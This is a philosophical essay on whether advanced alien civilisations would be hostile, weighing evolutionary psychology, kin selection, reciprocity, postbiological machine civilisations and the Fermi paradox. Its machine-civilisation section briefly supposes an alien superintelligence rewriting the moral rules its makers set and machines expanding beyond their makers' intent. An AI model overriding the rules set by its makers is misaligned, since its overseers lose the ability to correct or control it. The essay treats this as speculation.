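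Todd and Miller expect their arguments to cover intelligence that is spread across a group, as in social insects. A honeybee swarm looking for a new home sends out scouts, which dance longer for better sites and so attract more scouts to those sites. The swarm usually settles on a good site, although few scouts have compared two. The colony can make this choice without any single bee wanting the result. If a technological species worked like this, we might learn little about its policies from the motives of its members.

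Ants also show that cooperation within a group doesn't imply peace with outsiders. Argentine ants form supercolonies that stretch for many kilometres, and workers from distant nests within one supercolony treat each other as nestmates. Where two supercolonies meet, their workers kill each other in huge numbers.

Octopuses are the best evidence for premise 2. Their last common ancestor with humans lived roughly 550 million years ago and had nothing like the brain of either, yet octopuses get hungry, explore, play and hide from danger. Octopuses and humans both inherited nerve cells and some of the same signalling chemicals, including dopamine, so they are not fully independent cases. But the resemblance still suggests that selection tends to produce drives in active animals with complicated lives.

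Octopuses are also mostly solitary, but this is probably only weak evidence against Todd and Miller's expectation that intelligence comes from social species, at least for intelligence capable of building radio telescopes. Most octopuses live only a year or two, and the mother dies at about the time her eggs hatch, so the young can't learn from her. This makes it hard for even a clever octopus to build on what earlier octopuses worked out.

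A species with radio telescopes presumably had ancestors that moved around, handled things and learned from one another. Premise 2 is therefore probably true of such a species at the time its intelligence evolved, unless it was something like a bee swarm or had a designer. Even if the premise is true, the species' drives need not be hostile.

### Conway Morris and the acquisitive alien

One argument linking drives to conflict relies on convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at similar solutions. Conway Morris (2022) gives many examples in *The Paradoxes of Evolutionary Convergence*. Vertebrates and octopuses each evolved a camera-like eye from a common ancestor that had at most a simple eye-spot. Sabre-teeth appeared in cats and in relatives of the marsupials, and similar teeth appeared in fish. One variant of photosynthesis has evolved scores of times.

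Conway Morris thinks these cases reveal deep limits on what life can be like. Evolution also often reuses old parts, so many of the ingredients of a nervous system already existed in single-celled organisms. He thinks even mass extinctions change little in the long run, and that something like a human was bound to evolve. Without the asteroid that hit Earth 66 million years ago, he argues, a cooling climate would still have let warm-blooded, intelligent mammals displace the dinosaurs, perhaps 50 million years later than they did. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould held the opposite view, that the history of life would come out very differently if we could rerun it.

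According to Live Science's *Study*, Conway Morris argued in a 2011 paper that intelligent aliens would be much like us, and that our "far-from-glorious history" should therefore make us wary of them. The article describes these aliens as acquisitive and hungry for resources. In *Predicting extraterrestrials*, the abstract of a talk from the same year, Conway Morris (2011) wrote that the science-fiction idea of repulsively unfamiliar aliens is almost certainly wrong, but that the idea of very dangerous ones "may well be correct".

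The evidence gets weaker at each step of this argument. Eyes converge because light behaves the same way everywhere and only a few designs focus it well. Human-like intelligence is harder to call convergent, since it has appeared only once, or perhaps twice if we count Neanderthals separately. Conway Morris himself insists that there is a wide gap between human minds and those of apes and crows, and asks why only humans developed such minds. He can reply that the ingredients of human-like intelligence, such as tool use and play, have evolved many times, but we know much less about how often they combine. Wills (2016), a palaeobiologist, asks why aliens shouldn't look more like insects than humans, since insects are by far the most species-rich group on Earth.

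The step from intelligence to greed has the least support. Chimpanzees and bonobos are equally close relatives of ours and look very similar. Chimpanzees patrol their borders and sometimes kill their neighbours, while bonobo groups often meet and feed side by side. If such similar apes can treat outsiders so differently, we can't infer much about hostility from convergence in bodies and brains. At the other extreme, *Life, its origin, and its distribution* argues that alien psychology should be far more diverse than anything on Earth, and that intelligent life may surround us without our recognising it. These claims are at least as speculative as Conway Morris's position, but the evidence does little to rule them out.

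Conway Morris doesn't expect to meet the aliens he warns about. He reasons that if human-like species were common, some would have arisen billions of years before us, and visitors would have eaten our ancestors in the Cambrian. Since nobody did, he concludes that we are probably alone. However, we would also expect no such visitors if other intelligent species exist but most of them are not acquisitive. He rejects that explanation because he is confident that aliens would resemble us, which is the claim in dispute.

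The psychologist Albert Harrison gave a milder reply in the Live Science article. He accepts that there may be very acquisitive civilisations, but thinks they might collapse or that coalitions of others might restrain them. He also cites a poll in which 86% of Americans thought aliens were more likely to be friendly than hostile, though this is evidence only of public opinion.

### What a message would advertise

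Todd and Miller give a similar warning without assuming that aliens resemble us in detail. Aliens who received a simple message from Earth would infer that its senders had probably developed technology only recently and still lived on the planet where they evolved. That planet would probably have water, oxygen and organic molecules, which may be scarce and valuable. Aliens used to finding resources in patches might also suspect that other habitable planets were nearby.

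A message would also indicate how strong its senders are, even if they didn't intend it to. A weak signal suggests an easy target, while a strong one suggests a threat worth neutralising, and we can't choose a safe level between them without knowing how strong the receivers are. Friendly details might not help, because information about our bodies, sex lives, ethics or art could disgust or bore the receivers. Todd and Miller think it is better "to stay an acorn than show off as a papaya", because a papaya attracts whatever wants to eat it.

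Parts of Todd and Miller's argument fit badly with the theory they use. By the marginal value theorem, a forager should stay longer in its current patch the further away the next one is. A civilisation light years from Earth therefore has a reason to use its own planetary system very thoroughly first. Disgust is an even weaker ground for fear. Todd and Miller explain that disgust makes animals keep their distance, but a species that found us disgusting from 100 light years away would already be far enough from us. They reply in effect that larger animals often squash disgusting ones, but people mostly do that to animals that have entered their homes.

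A deeper problem is that the theory may not apply to the aliens who would receive a message. Todd and Miller say they are concerned with "the initial, naturally evolved forms of ETI", before a species engineers its own mind or builds artificial intelligence. They accept that engineered minds may break free of the evolutionary pathways they describe. But when they discuss messages, they assume that any receivers are much more advanced than us and have understood evolutionary psychology for millennia. Such a species would have had plenty of time to engineer its own mind or build artificial intelligence.

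Todd and Miller could say that old motives might last anyway. Barkow, answering a similar objection in Cato Unbound (2014), pointed out that species change through selection, not time alone, and that sharks have been around for 450 million years. But a shark can't decide to edit its own appetites. Barkow goes on to ask whether aliens would choose to edit theirs, a question Todd and Miller's article doesn't settle.

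The tension weakens some of their warnings more than others. The warning about disgust depends on the receivers still having their ancestors' aversions. The warning about resources depends much less on evolved psychology, because any capable agent that wants something we have, and can easily take it, has a reason to do so. But it still depends on the receivers wanting what Earth has. Water and oxygen are valuable to creatures that drink and breathe, but they might not be if those creatures have changed themselves so that they no longer need to.

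George Michael argues that interstellar voyages would probably be worthwhile only for major purposes, and that plundering Earth would be neither practical nor desirable. Cockell and Lee note that the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, so alien predators might be unable to digest us, or might find us toxic. Todd and Miller don't think aliens would hunt us for food, but they do worry about the planet.

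### Kin, strangers and aliens

Many SETI researchers have assumed that aliens will transmit messages for our benefit. The 19 chapters of *Extraterrestrial Altruism* (Vakoch, 2014) examine this assumption and whether it makes biological sense, and the contributors disagree. Harold Geller argues that visiting aliens would probably be altruists, while Barkow looks for ways to draw out their altruism without setting off their xenophobia.

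Animals often make sacrifices for their own offspring. Penguins shelter their young through the Antarctic winter, and birds confront predators to feed their chicks. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 why this kind of altruism doesn't extend far beyond close relatives. His result weakens the optimistic argument that, because altruism is common in nature on Earth, evolution may well have produced it elsewhere too.

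By Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping another individual when rb > c. Here c is what the help costs the helper, b is what the recipient gains, both counted in offspring, and r is how closely the two are related. More exactly, r measures how much more likely they are than random members of the population to share a gene. If helping costs one offspring, the recipient has to gain the following:

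| Recipient | r | Gain needed to repay a cost of one offspring |
|---|---|---|
| Own child, or full sibling | 1/2 | More than 2 |
| Niece or nephew | 1/4 | More than 4 |
| First cousin | 1/8 | More than 8 |
| Unrelated member of the same species | 0 | No gain is enough |
| Alien | 0 | No gain is enough |

An animal that gives up one offspring so that its sister can have three more passes on more of its genes, because each of the sister's offspring counts for half of one of its own, and ½ × 3 = 1.5. If it gives up one so that an alien species can have a billion more, it gains nothing genetically, because its relatedness to them is 0.

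In Centauri Dreams' *SETI and Altruism* (2020), the journalist Keith Cooper concludes that kin selection gives aliens no reason to be kind to us, unless life spread between our worlds. Even then, shared ancestry probably wouldn't help, since humans and mosquitoes also share ancestors and don't treat each other any better because of it.

The table is less discouraging than it looks, because an alien is no less related to us than a human stranger is. People give blood for strangers, though kin selection doesn't explain why. Zero relatedness also gives no reason for hostility. If r is zero, the rule includes only the effect on the actor, so selection favours helping or harming a stranger only when doing so benefits the actor.

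Hamilton's rule also describes which dispositions spread, but animals don't calculate relatedness when they act on them. They rely on cues, which can mislead them. Reed warblers wear themselves out feeding cuckoo chicks that have killed the warblers' own young. Brin, who is sceptical about alien altruism, mentions mothers that nurse the young of other species and dolphins that push human castaways towards land. Kindness can therefore reach well beyond the relatives for whom it evolved. But this usually happens when the stranger looks or sounds like something that normally needs care, and a list of prime numbers from a distant star has little such resemblance.

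### Favours with a thousand-year wait

Unrelated animals can still gain from helping each other if they take turns. Suppose that with each favour the helper loses c and the recipient gains b, where b is larger than c, and that after each exchange there is a chance w that the two will meet again. If both keep helping, each gains b − c per meeting. They meet 1/(1 − w) times on average, so each can expect to gain (b − c)/(1 − w) in total. A cheat that takes the first favour and gives nothing back gains b only once, because its partner then stops helping. Cooperation yields more than cheating when (b − c)/(1 − w) > b, which simplifies to w > c/b.

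If a favour takes 1 unit of effort and is worth 5 to the recipient, cooperation is worthwhile as long as the chance of meeting again is more than 20%. Neighbours easily meet this condition. A civilisation sending a first message to a star 500 light years away would wait at least 1,000 years for a reply. If there is a 10% chance each century that one side or the other dies out or gives up, the chance that both last 1,000 years is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If there is also only a 1% chance that anyone is there and willing to answer, the chance of a reply falls to about 0.35%. The first reply would then have to be worth about 290 times the effort of sending the message to justify it. If the senders also value a benefit 1% less for each year they wait, it would have to be worth about six million times the effort.

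These numbers are only illustrative. Once two patient civilisations are talking, the 1% no longer applies, and a favour has to be worth only about 2.9 times what the giver gives up. Information can meet that threshold fairly easily, because its owner can share it and still keep it. Todd and Miller note that an idea, unlike food, can hold its value when many people have it, although they think evolved minds may hoard ideas anyway. So reciprocity could keep an interstellar conversation going, but it doesn't explain well why anyone would start one. Cooper makes the same complaint about the free "Encyclopedia Galactica" that some SETI enthusiasts hope to receive, and cites Brin's point that a civilisation that has given away all its knowledge has nothing left to trade.

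The long wait also weakens the motive for plunder. A raiding party travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take 5,000 years to cover 500 light years, and another 5,000 to bring anything home. Pessimists who cite distance as a reason for aliens not to bother being kind must also consider it when they discuss plunder. This argument doesn't apply to settlers who never mean to go home, or to a civilisation that strikes first because it fears us, since neither needs anything sent back.

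### Peace at home

Another argument for benign aliens is that building technology such as a radio telescope takes cooperation. Dunér, in *Interstellar Intersubjectivity*, a chapter in Vakoch's volume, argues that advanced technology needs a complex and lasting social system with some regulated way of collaborating, such as ethics. This seems right, and it rules out a civilisation whose members only rob each other. Humans sustain cooperation partly by punishing freeloaders, even when doing so leaves the punisher worse off. Harrison adds that human societies seem to be moving towards more peaceful coexistence, so older alien societies may have moved further.

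Cooper is unconvinced. A civilisation could be peaceful internally but xenophobic towards outsiders, somewhat like Argentine ants, or peaceful only because a dictatorship enforces it. It is also disputed whether human violence has declined over the long run, and even a clear decline would be evidence from one species over a very short time.

The physicist James Trefil and the planetary scientist Michael Summers, whom Cooper's interviewer quotes, expect aliens to be about as warlike as we are. They illustrate this with two hikers who meet a hungry bear. One takes off his backpack to run, explaining that he only needs to outrun the other hiker. The story makes a fair point about competition, but the man survives because he is faster than his companion, not because he hates him. Cooper answers that on a harsh enough planet, the survivors might be the ones who worked together.

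A species' evolutionary history could strongly affect how hostile it is to other minds. In a passage quoted in Cato Unbound (2014), Barkow imagines aliens that became intelligent while competing with a rival intelligent species, whereas humans mostly competed with other bands of humans. Such aliens might have developed "an automatic, unthinking hostility" to any other intelligence. Brin asks what morality would look like if lions, solitary tigers or bears had become intelligent. Male bears often kill cubs, and intelligent bears might condemn this or write great literature praising it.

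Brin thinks aliens could be altruistic, but that we have no right to assume they are. People used to cut up stranded whales for food, whereas today they try to save them. Brin attributes this change to knowledge, a culture that values including outsiders and, above all, having enough to eat. No law of nature guarantees these conditions, but a rich and well-informed alien civilisation might have all three. Brin thinks aliens are more likely to be fair than generous, since many animals trade favours but few give anything away to strangers.

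Cato Unbound's *Evolution Won't Go Away* (2014) quotes the economist Robin Hanson's prediction that very old and advanced alien civilisations "should not be either generically friendly or generically hostile to outsiders". He expects them to be good at working out when friendship or hostility would serve their goals. If so, we could infer little from their ancestors' temperament about how they would treat us, unless they still had the goals evolution gave them.

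## Whether evolved motives would survive in machine civilisations

Premise 4 is that the drives evolution gave an alien species would persist in the advanced civilisation we might meet. Many writers on SETI doubt this because they expect such a civilisation to be postbiological. Natural selection would not have built the machines that replaced the original organisms, so the machines might not share those organisms' hunger, fear and ambition.

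### Why the oldest civilisations might be machines

Dick (2003), a historian of astronomy, makes the most detailed case in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, starting from the ages of stars. The oldest stars in our galaxy formed 10 or 11 billion years ago. If intelligence takes about as long to evolve elsewhere as it did here, the galaxy's first intelligent species could have appeared four or five billion years ago, around when the Earth formed.

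Nobody knows how long a technological civilisation lasts, since the only example is ours. Dick thinks some part of civilisation would probably survive even a nuclear war, and that a species with self-sufficient settlements in space could also survive asteroid impacts, so lifetimes of millions or billions of years are possible. Culture also changes much faster than bodies. Dick estimates that a civilisation is still biological during its first century of electronic computing, then becomes a mixture of organisms and machines, and is almost certainly postbiological after 1,000 years.

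If the biological stage lasts 1,000 years and the whole civilisation lasts a billion, only one civilisation in a million is biological at any given time. Most existing civilisations would still be machines even if most civilisations died out early. Suppose 999 in every 1,000 die out after 1,000 years, while still biological, and the remaining one lasts a billion years. Together, the 1,000 civilisations spend about a million years as organisms and a billion as machines, so about 99.9% of the civilisations that exist at any moment are machines.

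The calculation is much more sensitive to civilisations that decline to change. If one long-lived civilisation in ten stays biological, then roughly one existing civilisation in ten is biological, not one in a million. Dick therefore needs nearly every long-lived civilisation to make the transition, and he argues that they would because of what he calls the Intelligence Principle. Under this principle, culture evolves mainly through efforts to preserve and increase a society's knowledge and intelligence, and "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved". Knowledge gives individuals and societies an advantage over their rivals, just as bigger brains helped *Homo sapiens* outcompete other hominids, so a society that could become more intelligent and chose not to would be taking a serious risk.

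The astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio reach the same conclusion in Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*. They argue that chemistry and metabolism limit the size and power of organic brains, perhaps to not much more than ours, but don't limit computers in the same way. Machines may overtake us within a century or two and then keep developing for billions of years. Life around a star older than the Sun could have a billion-year head start, so we would be very unlikely to find it in the short period when its most capable minds were still organic. Machines also don't need liquid water or an atmosphere, and might prefer deep space to a planet.

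### A forecast or a hope

The theologian Ted Peters thinks this reasoning treats a hope as a finding. In *Outer space and cyber space*, Peters (2016) argues that the search for machine aliens borrows four assumptions from transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limitations with technology: that life on Earth is heading towards postbiological intelligence, that aliens who have evolved for longer will be more advanced, that superintelligence goes together with uploaded brains and disembodied minds, and that a drive towards greater intelligence guides evolution. He finds all four weak, and the last one weakest, because evolutionary biologists don't believe evolution has an internal direction towards intelligence.

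Peters is right about biology, but Dick's principle is about culture. People build better computers because they want them, and they could keep doing so for a long time without evolution having any direction. Dick also points out that his argument assumes no more than ordinary SETI does about how often intelligence evolves. He did have to assume that machines could match or exceed human intelligence, a bolder assumption in 2003 than it is now.

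The complaint does more damage to the word "will" in the Intelligence Principle. Dick admits that nobody has a good theory of cultural evolution even for humans, so he extrapolates from current trends and from the forecasts of enthusiasts such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil. He accepts that these forecasters may underestimate moral resistance to replacing our species, but his reply, that this resistance may weaken as the Intelligence Principle takes effect, assumes that the principle is true.

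Rivalry is a better reason to believe the principle. A society that fears its neighbours may feel it has to build smarter machines before they do. This reason is strongest where competition is fierce, and a single stable government ruling a whole planet could more easily choose not to build them. It also makes the principle hard to reconcile with the expectation that machine civilisations would be peaceful, because the civilisations most likely to build machine successors would be those under the most competitive pressure.

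### The empire and the city

Even if most advanced civilisations are postbiological, they might still want what their makers wanted. In *Against the Empire*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2008) argues that most of those motives would lapse. He begins by arguing that transhumanists contradict themselves. They usually accept that natural selection explains why humans compete, have children and settle new land, and they expect our descendants to leave biology behind. Yet they predict that these descendants will spread across the galaxy, which Ćirković describes as using new means for the same old Darwinian ends.

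He compares two deliberately simple models. One, the "empire-state", treats limits to growth as obstacles that it can overcome. It spreads from star to star, uses the resources of an ever larger region and keeps increasing its population. It is on its way to Type III on the scale devised by the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, which ranks civilisations by the energy they use. A Type III civilisation uses the resources of an entire galaxy.

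The "city-state" stays in or near its own planetary system and concentrates on efficiency, above all in computation. It willingly accepts some limits because size makes a computing civilisation less efficient. Even the nearest star is more than four light years away, so a question sent there would get no answer for over eight years. A mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a human would experience that wait as more than 8,000 years.

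The main argument for the city-state is about motivation. On Earth, a species that fills every available habitat improves its chances of survival and leaves less room for competitors. Ćirković says that this tendency to spread comes from natural selection and isn't a basic property of life or intelligence. He asks us to imagine uploaded minds, copied from brains into computers, that live in virtual cities like those in Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*. They have no genes to pass on and no biological kin. No other species competes with them, and their environment poses no serious threat. They can copy themselves whenever they like, using few resources. The usual biological explanations for colonisation therefore no longer apply.

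Ćirković adds several arguments that don't rely on the loss of biological motives:

- Interstellar expansion is likely to remain expensive, especially if someone already lives at the destination. He thinks that even European colonial empires probably cost more than they brought in.
- A civilisation needn't leave home when its star runs out of fuel. Nuclear fusion turns less than 1% of a star's mass into usable energy, and the gravitational field of the dead star could supply at least ten times as much.
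- Colonists would contaminate or destroy alien biospheres. NASA has already changed the final course of its Galileo spacecraft to avoid any chance of contaminating Jupiter's moon Europa.
- A government with huge colonial forces might turn them on its own citizens.
- Empires are unusual even in human history. Ćirković counts no more than about two dozen, compared with countless city-states, though he calls this his weakest argument.

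These would also be reasons for organisms to stay at home, so they make expansion less likely in general without showing that machines would want it less than their makers did. The argument about motivation is relevant to that question, but it depends on competition having ended. In *Theories Of Unnatural Selection*, Hanson expects "vast and rapid competition and selection" to continue after biology, in which case new pressures to expand could replace the old ones.

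Ćirković's city-state also still has a goal. He calls optimisation its "existential imperative", but a civilisation needs something to optimise for, and leaving biology behind doesn't supply it. He suggests that success means being able to shape one's surroundings to one's wishes, and that digital surroundings are the easiest to shape. This may be true, but computers need matter and energy, so a civilisation that always valued more computation might eventually want more than one star could provide. Communication delays between stars would matter little for calculations that can run separately, with their results sent back later.

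Ćirković allows his city-states to bring resources home from nearby systems. If one of those systems were ours, the difference between harvesting and conquest might not matter to us. He also expects city-states to monitor the galaxy with miniature probes, much as Greek cities kept scouts and agents abroad, and mentions a proposal that city-states might contain would-be empires. A city-state that did this would not want to rule us, but it might have a reason to stop us if we seemed likely to become an empire.

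A civilisation might also combine the two models. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that a computing civilisation could keep most of its activity in one efficient place while sending probes, archives and seed systems that need few resources to other stars as a backup. This seems at least as reasonable as staying at home, because a backup can be useful without communicating quickly with the original.

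### What the silence can tell us

Ćirković's other evidence is that we haven't seen any empires. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations when even one could have spread across the galaxy in a small fraction of the galaxy's age. Ćirković reports that the galaxy's Earth-like planets are typically about 1.8 billion years older than Earth, which makes the puzzle harder. He proposes that advanced civilisations exist but don't expand. They would also be hard to see, because a very efficient civilisation would leak little energy into space, just as an efficient street light sends little light into the sky. We are therefore more likely to notice wasteful civilisations than efficient ones.

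The silence is evidence against the existence of many empires, but it is equally consistent with there being nobody out there. Ćirković accepts that it isn't conclusive by itself. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) uses the same silence to argue that machines will never become conscious, since otherwise we would see them colonising the universe. This argument assumes that conscious machines would want to colonise, which *Against the Empire* was written to challenge. Someone who rejects that assumption can't infer anything about machine consciousness from the silence.

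Rees and Livio also use the end of natural selection to explain why we have not detected aliens. They say people who find the Fermi paradox puzzling tend to imagine aliens as aggressive and expansionist, because Darwinian evolution tends to reward those traits. In their view, posthuman evolution won't involve natural selection and so "need not be aggressive or expansionist at all". Machine civilisations might last for a billion years while leading quiet, contemplative lives.

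The claim that evolved motives need not survive is modest, and it is a good reply to anyone who says that advanced aliens must be aggressive because their ancestors evolved. It is too weak to explain the silence if civilisations are common, because a single expansionist civilisation could be visible across the galaxy. If there were 100 civilisations and each independently had a 99% chance of staying quiet, the chance that all of them did would be about 37%. With 1,000 civilisations, it would be about 1 in 23,000. Ćirković doubts that catastrophes explain the silence for a similar reason: it's unclear that they would stop every civilisation in a galaxy with so many habitable places. His own city-state explanation has the same problem unless there is strong pressure on nearly every civilisation to adopt the same way of life.

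Rees and Livio conclude that we won't be able to fathom the motives or intentions of any entities that SETI finds. This is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that these entities lead quiet lives. If we can't understand their motives, we have no more reason to expect contemplation than conquest. The two claims are compatible if quiet lives are only one possibility among many, as the word "maybe" in the article suggests. But then Rees and Livio give us no reason to be less afraid of machine aliens than of any other kind. Dick has a similar problem. He says that we can't predict the nature of much older civilisations because we don't know their motives, yet he also expects their machines to be keen to study us and more interested in receiving messages than in sending them.

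*Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) predicts that machine intelligences would spread far faster than the organisms that made them, but would ignore biological life because it would be neither a threat nor a resource. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) concludes that very advanced AIs don't colonise everything they can reach, because evolution pushes them to cooperate and further growth brings them less and less benefit. Machines might therefore expand without being hostile, or limit their expansion while still evolving, so knowing whether natural selection has ended isn't enough to predict either expansion or hostility.

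### Losing the origin of a motive

Ćirković, Rees and Livio all infer that once natural selection ends, the motives it produced would fade, or at least could. But a motive persists after the process that created it stops, unless something removes it. Many people in rich countries still crave sugar and fat, although the shortages that made these cravings useful ended there generations ago.

Organisms often lose traits over time once those traits stop being useful, because selection no longer removes the mutations that damage them. This is partly why some fish in dark caves have lost their eyes. If each generation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a trait that no longer matters, fewer than 1% of lineages will still have it after 5,000 generations. Machines that copied themselves exactly would never lose traits this way. Exact copying would help end natural selection, but it would also preserve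 whatever motives the machines already had.

They might still change their motives on purpose. Barkow asked whether aliens would choose to edit their appetites, and humans would probably edit some of theirs. Many people would give up a phobia or a craving for cigarettes, but far fewer would give up their love for their children, even if they knew how natural selection had produced it. A species would have to use its existing motives to decide which ones to keep, so it would probably begin by removing those it regretted. It might get rid of rage but keep ambition, or loyalty to its own kind.

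How much the first machines inherit also depends on how they are made. An uploaded mind starts with all the motives of the person it copies. Uploads are therefore an odd example for Ćirković to choose, because they are the machines most likely to have biological motives. Peters complains that transhumanists conflate superintelligence with uploading, and the distinction matters here because a machine built from scratch might inherit very little.

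Machines modelled on brains fall between these extremes. In *Alien Minds*, the philosopher Susan Schneider considers biologically inspired superintelligences especially important for thinking about aliens. Engineers who copied the design of a brain without fully understanding it could accidentally copy a fear of strangers, if that fear were linked to abilities they wanted to keep.

Designers could also pass on hostile aims deliberately. Dick says that AI might have dark purposes because its biological makers programmed them in or because it later evolved them. His example is the Berserkers in Fred Saberhagen's science fiction, machines instructed to find and destroy life. A frightened species might build something similar. Its machines might feel no fear, but they would still carry out the policy that fear had produced. Although they would still be dangerous, premise 4 would technically be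 false because the drive itself had died out.

A civilisation's good intentions might not carry over to its machines. In Nautilus' *It May Not Feel Like Anything to Be an Alien*, Schneider warns that moral rules are hard to make foolproof, and that a superintelligence could rewrite them anyway, so contact with an alien AI might be even more dangerous than contact with biological aliens. A machine could also be dangerous without inheriting any hostility. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2016) argues that even a species of "monks who have forsaken all worldly gain" might carelessly build a superintelligence that expands.

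If machines did lose their makers' evolved motives, they would lose the friendly ones too. Ćirković includes the protection of infants among the motives he expects to become marginal. Yet his ethical argument against the empire depends on machine civilisations caring about alien biospheres, and his political argument depends on them disliking tyranny, an aversion he hopes future generations will share. Concern for others and resentment of bullies probably have evolutionary roots too. If they can survive the transition to machines, perhaps ambition can as well, and if they can't, both arguments become much weaker.

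The transition to machines weakens premise 4, but it doesn't give us a good reason to believe the opposite. The ancestral environment of a postbiological civilisation would be a poor guide to its behaviour, because accidents of design and later editing could have greatly changed its motives. I expect the inherited motives that the makers were proud of to last longest, and those could include a desire for conquest.

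### Would technological intelligence last?

All these arguments assume that intelligence persists once it has produced advanced technology. In an earlier essay, *Permanence*, Ćirković considers the possibility that natural selection would eventually eliminate intelligence. The idea comes from Karl Schroeder's 2002 science-fiction novel of the same name, whose characters explore a galaxy full of the remains of dead civilisations.

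In the novel, intelligence is an adaptation that a lineage keeps only while it is useful. Humans could use elaborate equipment to live in a swamp, but over thousands or millions of years, wars, uprisings and technical failures would disrupt it. Whenever the equipment broke down, the crocodiles would return, because they need only swim and eat to survive there. A species needs conscious thought only for problems it hasn't mastered, so one that had completely mastered its technology might maintain it by instinct. Eventually, descendants adapted to live without tools or culture would replace the tool-users on one world after another.

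Schroeder's characters find that natural selection outlasts intelligence, which is nearly the reverse of what Rees and Livio expect. If Schroeder is right, the galaxy's oldest lineages may be thoroughly Darwinian and have strong drives, but no technology to act on them. Some might even be detectable. Ćirković mentions the palaeontologist David Raup's 1987 suggestion that animals without human-like intelligence could evolve to communicate by radio.

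Ćirković raises two serious problems with Schroeder's idea and doesn't present it as the solution to the Fermi paradox. Survival in mass extinctions often depends more on luck than on adaptation, so adaptation can't fully explain which lineages last. A civilisation that saw the danger could also protect itself with many layers of safeguards, each of which takes over when the others fail. Suppose it has ten, each with a 10% chance of failing in any given million years before the civilisation repairs it. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same million years is 1 in 10 billion, and the chance of this happening within a billion years is about 1 in 10 million. But the failures might not be independent, since all ten safeguards could fail if the people who maintain them gradually lose the ability to understand them.

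Schroeder's process also requires descendants that differ from one another and inherit their differences, so it threatens civilisations that remain biological much more than machines that copy themselves exactly. Ćirković later suggested, in *Post-postbiological evolution?* (2018), that many postbiological civilisations would still merge back into the living universe by another route, until nobody could distinguish the products of their culture from the natural environment.

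*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) revives the doubt about intelligence with evidence from Earth. Klotz points out that horseshoe crabs and their relatives have lasted for more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and cyanobacteria for billions of years. When an asteroid killed off most of the dinosaurs, the animals that survived tended to be small, to eat many kinds of food, and to burrow or live in water. Mammals' brains grew larger afterwards, as mammals spread into the habitats the dinosaurs had left. Klotz also cites research showing that mammals with bigger brains face a greater risk of extinction, partly because they reproduce more slowly, although bigger brains seem to help individual birds survive.

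Schroeder imagines intelligence fading away once it is no longer useful, but Klotz thinks intelligent species may destroy themselves first. He argues that general intelligence appears to be the only biological strategy that threatens the existence of its own species, through inventions such as nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics. He suggests, more tentatively, that this could explain why we see no other civilisations. He also thinks artificial general intelligence could inherit the same weakness, even if its goals matched ours.

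The comparison with horseshoe crabs is unfair to humans because it compares a group of related species with a single species. Mammals as a group have existed for about 200 million years. The oldest surviving lineages are also a very selective sample, since most lineages without general intelligence have died out too. Other organisms have also created dangers for themselves. Cyanobacteria filled the atmosphere with oxygen, which was poisonous to many organisms, and some geologists think this also set off a severe ice age that cyanobacteria themselves had to survive. Klotz concedes that no species in past mass extinctions could foresee an asteroid and deflect it.

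Klotz's argument that we don't yet know whether technological intelligence lasts is still convincing, since our species has existed for only 300,000 years and has only recently become able to destroy itself. If most civilisations destroy themselves, the survivors won't be a random sample of evolved minds. They might have survived by giving up their aggression, as Sagan hoped, or by defeating every rival first.

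## Whether competition among civilisations would favour expansion

A civilisation of contented machines might want nothing beyond its own planetary system, like Ćirković's city-states, but other civilisations could still take the rest of the galaxy. Given enough time, civilisations that expand would become common, whatever their reasons for expanding. This is the strongest reply to the view that advanced aliens outgrow Darwinian motives, because it holds even if they do, provided that a few civilisations expand for some other reason.

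Suppose 1,000 civilisations each start with one system. Ten of them double their number of systems every million years, and the other 990 stay at one. After 20 doublings, the ten expanders hold 10 × 2^20 systems, or about 10.5 million. Although 99% of the civilisations never expanded, more than 99.99% of occupied systems belong to expanders.

Slow ships would be enough for this. If stars are five light years apart, each expander's million or so systems would fit within about 300 light years of its home, and it has had 20 million years to reach them.

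The calculation doesn't depend on why civilisations expand, either. One might expand because it fears its neighbours, another because it has lost control of its mining robots. *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence* describes a civilisation that spreads unintentionally, because it tries to keep its population density steady while the stars it lives around drift. As long as new settlements resemble the ones that founded them, the process meets the three conditions for natural selection, with civilisations in place of organisms.

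### The frontier and the wildfire

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models how this kind of selection would affect the colonists themselves. "Seeds" travel between "oases" such as stars, grow colonies there and launch more seeds. Nobody can reserve an empty oasis, so the first seed to land gets it. Hanson assumes that colonists' values vary or can change, that colonies are free to act on their values, and that colonisation has gone on for a long time without meeting a rival wave.

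Under these assumptions, the colonists at the front end up moving at the highest average speed they can sustain. Suppose that, on average, two seeds from each oasis at the front survived to found new colonies. Some colonists could then launch sooner, with fewer resources, and still average one surviving seed per oasis. They would pull ahead without dying out, and their descendants would make up the front. This continues until exactly one seed per oasis survives on average, however many each oasis launches.

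A colony with resources R can launch R/C seeds if each seed uses C resources. If A seeds have to leave for one to arrive, R/(CA) seeds succeed. Selection at the front maximises the distance between oases divided by the time between generations, as long as R/(CA) is at least 1.

In the model, making a seed tougher greatly improves its chance of surviving a trip. If a plain seed has one chance in a trillion, a seed that can penetrate twice as far has one in a million, and a seed that can penetrate four times as far has one in a thousand. A thousand of the toughest seeds would therefore yield as many survivors, on average, as a trillion plain ones.

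Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks, because frontier colonists would take whatever supports rapid growth and leave the rest. Any who fell behind but kept their ancestors' preferences would hurry to catch up, and would have little interest in talking to us or building huge structures. A wave of colonisation could have passed through our part of the galaxy and missed our solar system. In that case, Hanson expects a distant front of new colonisation, a local shortage of resources that allow rapid growth, and perhaps some abandoned mines and dead seeds.

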